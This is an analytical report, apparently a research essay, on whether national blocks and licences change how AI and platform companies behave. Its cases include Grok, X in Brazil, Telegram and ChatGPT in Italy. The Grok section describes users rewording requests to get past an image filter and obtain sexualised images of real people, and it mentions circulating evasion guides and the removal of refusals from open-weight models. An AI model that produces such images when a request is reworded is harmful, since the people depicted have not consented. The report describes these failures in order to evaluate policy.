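Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok for *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February, two days after Indonesia's announcement. Grok still sexualised photos, even when the reporters warned that the people in them did not consent. However, Grok's public account was producing far fewer images than in January (Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*).

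Fontana and colleagues have the best data on the public account after the changes. They collected about two million Grok conversations on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and analysed the roughly 50,000 in which Grok made an image. A multimodal model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to ask for a sexualised image of a real person and get one. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, or about 3% of the conversations with images. The figure is 2.94% without the 57 cases where users said the photo was of themselves.

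The 3% figure can't be compared with the 41% from early January because they measure different things. Conger and colleagues counted every sexualised image of a woman, while Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which someone explicitly asked for such an image of a real person and Grok complied. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the changes and say they cannot tell whether the rate rose or fell. The total number of public images did fall sharply, but that fall began with the paywall.

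In their breakdown of requests, swimwear featured in only 5.2% of the confirmed cases, after X had promised to stop edits into "revealing clothing such as bikinis". The filter may have worked for swimwear, but users got similar images by asking for shirts with open buttons, see-through fabric, new poses or a bunny costume instead. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so X could have cut the total substantially by suspending them.

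The problem continued through the year. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and guides to evading the restrictions were circulating openly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued several Musk companies, arguing that they had left out safeguards to attract users. The company replied that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" misused the tool (Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, 2026).

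Malaysia's stated condition for ending its block was "effective safeguards". X delivered part of what the regulator asked for, mostly changes to the public display of the images.

### Brazil and X, 2024

In Brazil, a single judge blocked X after the company publicly refused his clear demands. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court had ordered X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. Musk called this censorship. On 17 August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office, which left the court with nobody in the country to serve with orders. Moraes gave the company 24 hours to name a legal representative and suspended X on 30 August when it did not. Anatel, the telecoms regulator, passed the order to the country's internet providers. Moraes also threatened people who used a VPN to reach X with fines of 50,000 reais a day.

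One of those providers was Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX. Moraes had frozen Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts to cover X's unpaid fines because he considered the companies one economic group. Starlink told Anatel that it would not block X until its accounts were unfrozen. Anatel's president warned that Starlink could lose its licence, and within days it agreed to block X. The court later took 18.35 million reais from the two companies' accounts to pay the fines.

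X came back briefly on 18 September, after it moved its traffic to Cloudflare's servers. X called this inadvertent, and Anatel worked with Cloudflare to restore the block. By early October X had blocked the accounts, appointed a representative and paid fines totalling 28.6 million reais. Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October, after 39 days.

X refused for months to block those accounts or name a Brazilian representative, then gave way less than six weeks after it was blocked. No other government was demanding either step, so Brazil's pressure is the most likely explanation. The frozen money and the threat to Starlink's licence also helped, so it is impossible to say how X would have responded to the block alone.

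Starlink is now a sister company of the one that makes Grok. The defendants in the Virginia and Oregon cases include SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI, the AI subsidiary of SpaceX. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines license Starlink as an internet provider, so they could threaten its licence to put pressure on Grok. No government has yet done so, and punishing one company for another's conduct was controversial even in Brazil. Most other AI companies own no telecoms operator, so regulators could not put the same pressure on them.

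### Nigeria and Twitter, 2021–22

On 2 June 2021 Twitter deleted a post in which President Muhammadu Buhari had threatened separatists by recalling the civil war. Two days later the government announced it was suspending Twitter, and the Nigerian Communications Commission told mobile operators to cut off access. The suspension lasted 222 days, until 13 January 2022, and a West African regional court later ruled it unlawful.

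When the block ended, the government said that Twitter had agreed to set up a Nigerian company, appoint a country representative, pay local taxes and give officials a channel for raising complaints. This was a real concession on paper, but the details came mainly from the government, Twitter was to make most of the changes after the block was lifted, and Elon Musk bought the company later that year.

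Nigeria's block lasted more than five times as long as Brazil's. The two countries have similar populations, but Twitter probably earned much less in Nigeria, and the demands there were harder to accept. Opening a local office means paying staff indefinitely, and a hostile government could arrest them, while blocking a list of accounts is a single task.

### Telegram in India, Jordan and Iraq, 2026

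India's block of Telegram around the June 2026 medical entrance exam was different because the government had set its end date in advance. The IT ministry used Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which lets the central government order access blocks on grounds such as public order. The testing agency said it had first tried removing individual channels, groups and bots, but that this had not been enough (Prokerala).

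The accompanying order on message editing required Telegram to change its product. Telegram administrators could edit an old message while keeping its original timestamp, so after the exam a fraudster could insert the real paper into an earlier message and pass it off as proof of a leak (Constantin, 2026, *India blocks Telegram until 22 June over medical exam-cheating rackets*). The order covered only one feature in one country for two weeks. A similar order might require an AI company to switch off image editing before an election.

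Telegram's removal from the Apple and Google app stores strengthened the network block, because people who got round the block still couldn't easily install the app. Apple and Google control nearly all app downloads on phones, and both have too much business in India to ignore an order. Removal from the app stores would affect a chatbot less than a messaging app, since people can use most chatbots in a web browser.

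Jordan and Iraq both acted against Telegram on 16 November 2026. Jordan's Public Security Directorate, a police body, announced the block there and blamed the app for extremism, blackmail and illegal content (Telecompaper's *Jordan blocks access to Telegram nationwide citing security risks*). It made no specific demands of Telegram, so the company had no obvious way to get the block lifted.

Iraq's Communications and Media Commission ordered a block on Telegram on the prime minister's instructions, under a 2004 legislative order, and gave the company 30 days to comply with Iraqi law. It complained that Telegram had neither dealt with unlawful content nor cooperated with the authorities (Lee, *Telegram Access Suspended in Iraq*, 2026). Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, called this the second block in Iraq within a year (Kommersant, *Дуров сообщил о второй за год блокировке Telegram в Ираке*,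 2026). In May the commission had announced plans to restore the service, subject to technical work by the communications ministry (EconoTimes, *Iraq Orders Telegram Access Block With 30-Day Compliance Deadline*, 2026). A second block so soon suggests that the first did not produce lasting cooperation.

Iraq has had more success with a smaller request. In August 2023 it blocked Telegram over channels that leaked citizens' personal data. It lifted the block about a week later, saying the company had responded to the security agencies. Telegram said it had removed several such channels and handed over no private user data.

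| Case | Dates | Legal basis | Days blocked | What the government demanded | What the company conceded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter, Nigeria | 5 June 2021 to 13 January 2022 | Telecoms regulator's directive to operators | 222 | Local company and representative, taxes, cooperation on content | All of these, according to the government |
| X, Brazil | 30 August to 8 October 2024 | Supreme Court order | 39 | Block named accounts, appoint a representative, pay fines | All three |
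| Grok, Indonesia | 10 January to 1 February 2026 | Ministry's 2020 regulation on online services | 22 | An explanation, and safeguards against sexual deepfakes | A letter listing safeguards |
| Grok, Malaysia | 11 to 23 January 2026 | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | 12 | Effective safeguards, above all for women and children | A meeting, and confirmation that safeguards were in place |
| Grok, Philippines | 16 to 21 January 2026 | Telecoms commission's memorandum to internet providers | 5 | Safeguards against sexual deepfakes | A check of safeguards that X had already announced |
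| Telegram, India | 16 to 22 June 2026 | Section 69A, Information Technology Act | 6 (planned) | Disable message editing until 30 June | The end date did not depend on a concession |
| Telegram, Jordan | From 16 November 2026 | "Existing Jordanian law" | No end date set | Nothing specific | None announced |
| Telegram, Iraq | From 16 November 2026 | Legislative Order No. 65 of 2004 | No end date set; 30 days to comply | Compliance with Iraqi law, cooperation on content | None announced |

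### What the successes share

The companies gave way fastest when the change demanded was small compared with what they stood to lose. In Brazil, X had to block a list of accounts or lose a market of more than 20 million users, who were already trying rivals such as Bluesky. In Nigeria the potential loss was probably smaller and the change more expensive, and the dispute lasted seven months. Revenue seems to predict a company's response better than population does, so small states and large poor ones probably have less leverage.

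Blocking also works better when both sides can tell whether the company has complied. A judge can quickly check whether an account is still visible in Brazil. It is harder to check whether an image generator has "effective safeguards", so Malaysia and Indonesia had to rely on X's word for much of this. Iraq's demand for compliance with its laws is vaguer still. A vague demand makes it easy for a government to claim success, but also lets it keep a block in place for as long as it likes.

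Blocking can work whether or not the demands are good. The features that made Brazil's order effective would also help a government force a platform to silence political opponents, and critics of Moraes say he was doing roughly that.

### Which AI demands fit the pattern

An AI company can easily switch off a feature for users in one country. It can refuse to edit photos of real people, turn off a "spicy" mode, or stop a companion chatbot from talking to users who haven't proved their age. The rest of the product keeps working, and a regulator can test the changes with a phone and a local SIM card. It is also easy for the company to name a local representative and close the accounts of known abusers. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority won changes of this kind from OpenAI without a network block, because OpenAI chose to withdraw ChatGPT from the country until it had made them.

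The Grok case shows the limits of low-cost fixes for generative AI. An account is either blocked or not, but users can ask for a sexualised image in thousands of ways. A company can comply fully with a demand about bikinis while its users ask for wet T-shirts instead. Regulators would do better to demand a measurable result, such as a maximum success rate on a fixed set of test requests that they could repeat every month. That would cost the provider more, so regulators would need a larger market to get it to comply.

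Other demands look much less promising:

- A government might want a chatbot to stop helping fraudsters. But a scam message looks much like an ordinary business email, so there is no feature to switch off, and filters strict enough to matter would annoy honest customers.
- A demand to retrain a model or remove data from its training would cost a great deal and affect users everywhere. A provider would sooner leave all but the largest markets.
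- A demand for users' conversations is technically easy, but could cost the provider its reputation, and perhaps put it in breach of the law, in other countries.
- An app whose whole business is undressing people in photos can't concede without closing. Blocking might reduce its use, but it has no reason to bargain.
- Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

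A government also has little reason to bargain with a foreign provider if it wants people to move to domestic services, as Russia does, because the provider's compliance would hinder that move.

### What would settle the question

The best evidence on why Grok changed is probably in X's internal records. X decided on the paywall around 8 January and on the editing rule by 14 January, and staff messages from those days may show which governments the company was worried about. The European Commission's order to preserve Grok documents covers that period, but it expires at the end of 2026 unless extended. The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits could uncover such records if they get as far as exchanging evidence.

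The next time a country blocks an AI service, outside researchers could run a cleaner test by sending the same few hundred requests from that country and a similar neighbour before, during and after the block, using whatever route still works while it is in force. If the service changed only in the blocking country, the block or the threat of it would be the likely cause. If it changed everywhere at once, as the public Grok account did, the researchers would need to look at what was happening in larger markets that week.

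The most informative case would be a mid-sized country blocking a popular chatbot over a demand that no one else is making. The Grok blocks are weaker evidence because Grok had a limited presence in the Philippines and the three governments were asking for roughly what Britain and the EU were asking for. Nobody has yet tried this with a service as widely used as ChatGPT. The provider would have more to lose, and so would the government, because millions of voters would lose a tool they use every day.

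## How much AI use survives a block?

Blocking an AI service probably drives away many casual users but few of the people who badly want it. The evidence is indirect, because researchers have had to infer use from Google searches, coding activity and the wording of scientific abstracts. The boldest claim about users kept after a block, 65 million a day in Russia, comes from the founder of the blocked app. Most of the research cited here on AI services dates from 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT was new and far fewer products had a built-in chatbot.

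### Blocking by name, by address and by inspection

When someone opens a chatbot's website, their device first looks up the site's IP address in the Domain Name System (DNS). The answer usually comes from a server at their internet provider, called a resolver. To block the site, the provider makes the resolver return a false address or none at all. This takes little work, since the provider only has to add a name to a list. But it stops only the lookups that the provider controls, so a device that gets the address some other way can still connect. It also blocks everything under a domain name, so the provider can't use it to block a single page or feature.

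A provider can instead block the IP address by having its routers drop all traffic to it. This works no matter how the device learned the address. The list of blocked addresses is hard to keep current, because a large service may use thousands and can change them quickly. X briefly came back in Brazil in 2024 because its addresses changed. Blocking an address also blocks unrelated services that share it, as happened with Italy's Piracy Shield. Cloud companies rent the same address to different customers over time, so a block can also affect a later customer.

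The third method is deep packet inspection, which uses network equipment to examine passing data for signs of a particular service. Encryption hides the content, but often leaves the site's name or a recognisable traffic pattern visible. Inspection also lets a government slow a service down without cutting it off. Russia's regulator, Roskomnadzor, did this to YouTube, so that videos loaded slowly or not at all, according to *YouTube, WhatsApp blocked in Russia* (Strelnikov, 2026). Inspection is the most expensive method, since the equipment has to keep up with all the traffic. Alexey Uchakin, a telecoms expert whom Strelnikov cites, presumed that Roskomnadzor had limited capacity for it. If a service disguises its traffic, the regulator must either let it through or block everything that looks similar.

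Some users get round all three methods, often with a VPN. That puts pressure on the government to block VPNs too, and VPN blocking has done the worst damage to other services.

### What China and Russia blocked in 2024

In *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms*, Berger and Shavitt (2024) tested for DNS blocking worldwide. They asked more than 850,000 resolvers for the addresses of 61 AI sites between 1 March and 29 April 2024, and checked whether each answer pointed to the right network. They found large-scale blocking only in China and Russia.

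In China, Berger and Shavitt found 14 of the 61 sites blocked or probably blocked. About 97% of the DNS answers for ChatGPT were wrong and 1% were right. In Hong Kong and Macao, which have their own internet rules, fewer than one resolver in 200 blocked it. The 14 sites included Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, and Poe, which offers several companies' chatbots in one place, but not Claude, Midjourney or Google's Bard (now Gemini). For five of the 14, most queries timed out, which Berger and Shavitt attribute to their query system, so they only suspect that China blocked those five.

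The count of 14 is probably too low, because the study tested only one of the three blocking methods. OONI, a project that measures internet censorship, found that China was blocking Bard by address during the same period. The study also couldn't test features that share a larger site's domain name, such as OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. Nearly all the queries came from data centres in Europe and North America, and none came from homes in China or Russia, so the results could be wrong where resolvers treat foreign requests differently.

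Russia's blocking depended on the provider. Berger and Shavitt found two blocked sites, Meta's page for its Llama models and the homework service Course Hero. TransTeleCom, one of the largest providers, and the national university network blocked both, while DNS resolvers at Rostelecom, Beeline and MegaFon gave correct answers. Even within TransTeleCom, access to the Llama page could depend on which resolver answered, since 40% consistently blocked it, about 41% never did, and the rest alternated.

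Some providers probably blocked Llama's page as a side effect of Russia's 2022 ban on Facebook. The page used a technical name that Meta also uses for Facebook, and those providers blocked that name.

### AI inside other products

Shared domain names make it increasingly hard to block AI without blocking other services, because companies now put AI into products that people use for other things. A government can block Gemini's own website, but Google's AI summaries arrive with its search results, so blocking them at the network would mean blocking Google Search too. The Southeast Asian governments had a mild form of this problem in January 2026, when Grok still answered prompts inside X.

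Many AI services also reach users through other companies. A travel app may send a customer's question to its own server abroad, which passes it to OpenAI through a programming interface. The customer's internet provider carries only a connection to the travel app. China's list included two such intermediaries, Poe and another site where people could try ChatGPT alongside rival models, but missed a similar site run by the software company Vercel.

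An AI company can block its services in a country much more effectively than a network operator can. It knows which businesses buy access to its models and can require them to turn away users there. It can also switch off one feature and leave the rest running. A regulator who wants a thorough and precise block therefore needs the company's cooperation, but may not need a block at all if the company is willing to cooperate.

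### Italy and ChatGPT, 2023

Italy's 2023 action against ChatGPT, often called a ban, involved no network blocking. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, according to *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023). The Garante had found that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, produced inaccurate information about individuals, and did not check users' ages. *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (Garante privacy, 2023) records that the authority's president issued the order alone as an urgent measure and that the authority ratified it on 8 April.

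OpenAI responded by geoblocking Italy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

The authority then set terms for ChatGPT's return, listed in Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), a press release of 12 April. By the end of the month OpenAI had to:

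- publish a clear notice about its use of data, and show it to Italians before they signed up;
- ask new and existing users their age and turn away those who said they were under 18;
- base its training on users' data on consent or "legitimate interest", and not on its contract with them;
- give people, including non-users, ways to correct or delete false information about themselves and to object to the use of their data.

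OpenAI also had until 15 May to run a publicity campaign and until 31 May to submit a plan for proper age verification, which it would introduce by 30 September. ChatGPT came back on 28 April (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*), while the authority continued its investigation.

Economists used the sudden loss and return of ChatGPT in Italy as a natural experiment. They compared daily records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, for Italy and neighbouring countries. If Italian developers relied on ChatGPT and couldn't get it, their output should have changed compared with that of developers elsewhere.

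The first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), appeared within weeks. It used data on about 8,000 developers and reported that software releases by those who listed an employer or other organisation fell by half in the first two business days. Its other measures of output showed no significant drop. Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper a year later with a larger study, and the 50% fall is no longer their finding.

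*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) found no significant overall change in output. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period and found that output fell.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | More than 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
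| Period | Four working days before and four after the ban began | Eight weeks before, four during and four after |
| Measure of output | Whether a developer did any productive work on GitHub that day | Number of code changes, proposals and new projects each week |
| Overall effect | None that was significant | Down 6.4% |
| Less experienced developers | More active for a few days | Down 15.2% |

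The studies disagree most about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's wrong answers were wasting beginners' time, while Bonabi and colleagues think beginners had come to depend on it. But they define beginners differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky count anyone whose account dates from 2017 or later, about half the sample, and Bonabi and colleagues count only the newest quarter of accounts. Kreitmeir and Raschky also measured only four working days just before Easter, which is a short period. Bonabi and colleagues' study was longer, but oddly, its beginners had still not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. The ban could have caused lasting disruption, as the researchers suggest, or something else could have been affecting new Italian developers that spring.

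Only Kreitmeir and Raschky have data on people trying to get round the ban. On Monday 3 April, the first working day, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's scale, which measures searches for a topic relative to all searches in the country. The increase averaged about 21 points over the week and faded after three days. Use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is, rose by about 9% through its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, but hardly changed through the ordinary ones. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures for VPN use, so the fall in searches could mean that people had found a VPN or had given up.

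Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs made little difference to their results. They got similar numbers from the first week alone, when they thought few people would have had time to adopt one. I doubt this check works, because searches peaked on the first working day. In their week-by-week estimates, output was about 8% down in the first week of the ban and close to normal in the second and third, as one would expect if people adapted. It fell by about 7% again in the fourth week, which doesn't fit that explanation, although that estimate is only weakly significant.

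Neither study counted ChatGPT users, so their data can't show what share of use survived the ban. If output did fall, at least some developers must have lost access, and the searches suggest that others tried to keep it. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI, kept working throughout, so developers could comply with the ban and still use an OpenAI model.

### Scientific papers from countries without ChatGPT

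OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, among other countries, and China's government has restrictions of its own. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) examined whether this kept scientists from using ChatGPT by looking for traces of it in about 340,000 preprints (papers posted online before peer review). Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve". The researchers had ChatGPT polish abstracts written before it existed, then trained a classifier to tell the original and polished versions apart.

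By August 2023 the classifier flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access to ChatGPT. Over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, biology and medicine preprints with no author in a country with legal access were 7.9 percentage points more likely to show signs of ChatGPT use, after adjusting for field and month. The gap was 2.2 points in a sample dominated by physics, mathematics and computing.

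A restriction is unlikely to make people use a product more. Chinese scientists publishing in English presumably had more use for a writing assistant than Americans did, and they might have used it even more if OpenAI had given them access. Bao and colleagues tried to rule out this language explanation by comparing only Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and use was still 2.2 points higher where OpenAI offered no access. This comparison helps, but Japan and South Korea differ from China in other ways, including how much their universities reward publication.

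The comparison is cleanest before February 2023, when ChatGPT had no serious competitors. Bao and colleagues found no significant difference between countries in those months. However, their classifier also flagged 2% to 4% of abstracts from before ChatGPT existed, all or nearly all by mistake, and in the biology sample the rate in the early months was barely higher. There was so little real use to detect that a restriction could have halved it without producing a significant difference.

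The study also measures how many papers ChatGPT was used on, not how many people used it. Polishing an abstract takes a few minutes, once per paper, and one member of a laboratory can do it for everyone, so a little use can affect many papers. Bao and colleagues also acknowledge that scientists are more motivated than most people to get around a block. They cite research on digital piracy suggesting that restrictions deter casual users more than professionals, which would explain why a study of professionals found so little effect.

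In July 2024 OpenAI tightened its blocking of unsupported countries after it kept detecting API requests from China. Later measurements would need another method, because newer models write differently and Chinese scientists now have good domestic models.

### Russia against Telegram

Messaging apps have a longer record than chatbots, and Russia has tried to block Telegram twice.

In April 2018 a Moscow court ordered Telegram blocked because it would not give the security service the means to read users' messages. Telegram moved its traffic among addresses at Amazon and Google, so Roskomnadzor blocked those companies' addresses in bulk, more than 15 million at the peak. Shops, games and other businesses on the same clouds went offline, while Telegram largely kept working. Roskomnadzor gave up in June 2020. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, said the app's Russian audience had doubled during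 the ban to at least 30 million, in line with its growth elsewhere. The comparison with other countries is more informative than the total alone, but both come from the company.

The government was better equipped in 2026. Russian law now requires providers to use a national version of the internet's directory, and the state can inspect traffic centrally. In February Roskomnadzor removed YouTube and WhatsApp from the directory. In early April it moved to block Telegram despite objections from soldiers fighting in Ukraine, according to Global Voices' *AI warfare triggers Putin* (2026).

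It then tried to block VPNs, and about half of Russia's internet services stopped working, including banking apps and state services. Durov wrote that cash had briefly been the only way to pay across the whole country, and blamed the attempt to block VPNs (Telegraf.news's *Дуров объявил о начале «цифрового сопротивления»* (2026)). Nataliya Kasperskaya, a software entrepreneur generally loyal to the state, also blamed Roskomnadzor, then deleted her post and apologised. Whatever the technical fault was, blocking VPNs could cause such failures because banks and offices use encrypted connections that look much like a consumer VPN.

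The ministry for digital development also told large Russian websites to turn away VPN users from 15 April or lose their place on the "white lists" of approved sites (bne IntelliNews, *Russia orders major websites to block VPN traffic from April 15*, 2026). Apple removed more than 20 VPN services from its Russian app store at Roskomnadzor's request. A Russian who kept a VPN running all day to use Telegram would now have trouble using Yandex, the social network VK and the online shop Ozon. This makes evasion much harder for ordinary people than the Telegram block alone did, but it also forces Russian companies to turn away customers.

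Durov said in early April that 65 million Russians were still using Telegram every day through VPNs, and that more than 50 million of them were sending messages. That would be nearly half the population. He has a strong incentive to give a high number, and he gave it within days of the block, so it doesn't show whether people later stopped using Telegram. CNews's *Блокировки нипочем* (2026) offers some indirect support. It reports that advertisers were raising their Telegram budgets in June, although the competition authority had declared such advertising illegal. They presumably still expected readers, and the authority had not yet started issuing fines.

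Strelnikov, writing for the German broadcaster DW in February, gives a less favourable account of VPN use. In an anonymous survey about YouTube, 46% of respondents used it through a VPN, and another 24%, about a third of the VPN users, had a VPN but still had connection problems. Most of the rest lived outside Russia. The sample is badly skewed because Russia also blocks DW, so anyone answering from inside the country had probably already found a way round the block.

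The government says it restricted Telegram because the app broke Russian law and threatened citizens. In mid-2026, Communist members of parliament asked the digital ministry whether the policy was working. They said fraudsters were still calling Russians from abroad and crime involving messaging apps was not falling (Sovershenno Sekretno's *Депутаты ГД от КПРФ потребовали от Минцифры отчета* (2026)). Kommersant reported that by late July the security service had charged Durov with aiding terrorism.

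I expect a well-enforced block to remove a larger share of a chatbot's users than of a messaging app's, particularly where there is a decent local substitute. People put up with a slow VPN to use Telegram because their friends, neighbours and favourite channels are there, and moving alone is useless. Chatbot users don't have that reason to stay. A Russian who can't reach ChatGPT can switch to Yandex's or Sberbank's assistant in a minute and lose only some quality. Global Voices mentions that Russia may block foreign AI services in 2027, which could test this.

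### Casual users and determined abusers

A regulator trying to stop harm cares more about which users a block stops than how many. In an invented example, a million people in one country use a foreign image generator each week.

Of the million users, 989,000 never do anything harmful with the generator. Another 10,000 are opportunists, who each make one sexual deepfake a week because the tool is in front of them. The last 1,000 are determined abusers, who each make 20 a week. When the government blocks the generator, half of the ordinary users and half of the opportunists stop. Only one determined abuser in 20 stops, and the other 19 get round the block or find another tool.

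| Invented example | Before the block | During the block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary users | 989,000 | 494,500 |
| Opportunists | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Determined abusers | 1,000 | 950 |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 500,450 |
| Deepfakes per week | 30,000 | 24,000 |

A regulator could announce that a block has succeeded because use has halved, even though the number of deepfakes has fallen by only a fifth. In this example, determined abusers make most of the remaining deepfakes, and their output has fallen by just 5%. If the unfiltered tools they moved to led each of them to make 27 images a week instead of 20, the weekly total would be 30,650, slightly more than before the block.

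The result changes if opportunists do most of the harm. Suppose there are 100,000 of them and 899,000 harmless users, with everything else the same. The block still halves total use, but deepfakes fall from 120,000 a week to 69,000, a drop of more than 40%. The block's effect on harm therefore depends heavily on how much of the harm is done on impulse, which traffic figures alone don't show.

The Grok scandal involved both casual and determined users. Most of the people who made images in early January by replying to a post from the public account would probably never have looked for a specialist tool. After X added restrictions, nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, which is roughly what one would expect once the casual users had gone. This suggests that blocking helps most in the first weeks after a kind of abuse becomes popular, and much less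 against the people who remain.

Blocking looks less effective against fraud. A criminal who earns money from cloned voices or scam messages will pay for a VPN, and may be working outside the victims' country, where the block doesn't apply.

### What open-weight models change

A block can stop people from downloading an open-weight model, but not from running a copy they already have or sharing it on a disk. In 2024, China was blocking the download sites Hugging Face and Civitai, which specialises in image models.

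Restrictions achieve little once a model's files are public, as in the case of the Russian military industry. Russian developers build autonomous drones and guidance systems using open models such as Mistral, Qwen and Llama, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank cited by Global Voices. Neither sanctions nor some Russian providers' blocking of Llama's page kept the models from these developers. Russia's campaign against VPNs and foreign traffic may have hurt them more, because it threatens their access to GitHub and Hugging Face, and therefore to updates.

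Most people who lose access to a chatbot will not run a model at home instead. The largest models need expensive hardware, the user has to install software, and the models that fit on a laptop are weaker than the best hosted ones. But image generation and voice cloning, the tools behind sexual deepfakes and impersonation fraud, need much less computing power than the most capable chatbots, and a gaming computer is enough for both. Users can also remove the refusals that a developer trained into an open model, so an abuser who moves from a hosted service may face fewer limits than before.

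In the invented example, open-weight models mainly affect the 950. They give determined abusers an alternative that doesn't depend on a VPN, so a crackdown on VPNs doesn't affect it. They also limit what better blocking can achieve. Russia can make Telegram slower and more irritating every month because Telegram has to keep connecting, but it can't do the same to a model that someone has already downloaded.

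Network blocking still matters when someone turns an open model into a website or app for others. Many users of "undressing" tools install nothing and depend on small companies that host a model for them. A regulator can block those sites like any others, but they are cheap to set up under new names, so it would have to pursue dozens of small operators with little to lose in the country.

### A measurement that would settle it

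The AI company holds the best data on how much use survives a block. Counting visitors by apparent location fails during a block because people using VPNs seem to be somewhere else, but the company often knows which country an account belonged to beforehand from its phone number or payment card. It could take every account active in the country in the month before the block and report how many were still active one week, one month and three months into it. The same count for a similar country without a block would show how many people would have left anyway.

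The company could then divide the accounts by whether its safety systems had flagged them for abuse before the block began. If 40% of ordinary accounts stayed active and 90% of flagged ones did, that would support the critics of blocking. If the two rates were about equal, a block would reduce harm, though crudely. An outside auditor would need to check the flags, because companies have an interest in showing that blocks fail.

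Account data would miss anyone who switched to a different service or an open-weight model, so researchers would also have to measure harm to victims. For sexual deepfakes, they would compare reports from victims, schools and the police in the blocking country and a neighbouring one, before and during the block. A block attracts publicity, which increases reporting, so it would be more reliable to survey a random sample of people about whether anyone had made such an image of them. Surveys about people's own use are harder, at least in a country like Russia, where admitting to using a VPN could feel risky.

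A regulator could ask for the account figures as a condition of lifting a block, when the company has the most reason to cooperate. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines could have done this with xAI in early 2026.

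## Do licences and registration bring AI providers under local rules?

Large foreign companies usually register when a government has shown that it will block them if they don't. OpenAI registered in Indonesia within about ten weeks of a warning. Registration gives a ministry a contact and something it can later withdraw, but there is little sign yet that it changes what a chatbot does. China is the only country where a permit largely determines which chatbots the public can use, and the state there also controls the network.

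From the late 1990s, many governments similarly required a licence for internet telephone calls. Their experience shows why states want such licences and how long they can keep them in force.

### Licensing internet calls

Voice over internet protocol (VoIP) sends speech as data over the internet. Phone companies disliked it because international calls were among their most profitable products. When someone in London rings Addis Ababa by ordinary phone, the British carrier pays the Ethiopian one a fee for delivering the call. If both people use Skype, nobody pays the fee. The research firm TeleGeography estimated that people made 214 billion minutes of international Skype calls in 2013, compared with 547 billion by ordinary phone.

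Some businesses also brought foreign calls into a country over the internet and fed them into the phone network as local calls. Suppose the national operator charges 20 cents a minute to deliver a foreign call and 2 cents a minute for a local one. If a business disguises a million minutes of foreign calls a month, the operator loses $180,000 in monthly revenue.

The second reason was interception, since a licensed operator has to give the police a way to listen in. Skype encrypted its calls and had no equipment in most of the countries where people used it, so a wiretap order to the local operator produced nothing useful.

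Ethiopia, where the state owned the only operator, passed the harshest law. Its 2012 proclamation on telecoms fraud set three to eight years in prison for anyone providing phone calls through the internet, plus a fine of five times the estimated revenue. Customers faced three months to two years, even for negligent use. After an outcry abroad, officials said the law targeted businesses that disguised calls, not families on Skype. But using such a service remained an offence, so ordinary callers relied on the government not to prosecute them. The state monopoly lasted until 2022, when a consortium led by Kenya's Safaricom opened a competing network.

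The United Arab Emirates relied on network blocking. Only licensed operators could offer internet calls, and the two main ones, Etisalat and du, were largely state-owned. They blocked calls on Skype and WhatsApp but not WhatsApp messages, and Apple sold iPhones there without its FaceTime calling app. In January 2018 the operators began selling access to two approved calling apps, BOTIM and C'Me, for 50 dirhams (about $14) a month on a mobile plan. A migrant worker calling home could pay that or the ordinary international rate, or use a VPN. A 2016 amendment had set fines of 500,000 to 2 million dirhams for using a VPN to commit an offence. During the pandemic in 2020, the regulator also approved Zoom, Microsoft Teams and other work apps, but not WhatsApp calls.

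Saudi Arabia and Morocco restricted internet calls but later backed down. Saudi Arabia blocked the calling app Viber in 2013. In September 2017, to cut costs for businesses, it allowed internet calls on apps that met its regulator's requirements. In Morocco the three mobile operators cut off calls on WhatsApp, Skype and Viber in January 2016, and the regulator backed them, saying that such services needed a licence. Customers organised a boycott. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, estimated that the cutoff cost the economy $320 million. Calls resumed that autumn, days before Morocco hosted the United Nations climate conference.

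So the bans lasted where the state owned the operators and was willing to keep annoying employers and foreign residents. There, the licence became a short list of approved apps with a local partner that collected the money.

Unlike VoIP, a chatbot takes nothing from an operator's call revenue, and it uses very little data. Phone companies therefore have no reason to lobby against chatbots, and several now sell them. Any pressure for an AI licence has to come from officials who care about content, security or data. But businesses that use chatbots every day would complain about losing them, much as Moroccan businesses complained about losing Skype when VoIP was banned.

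### Indonesia's register

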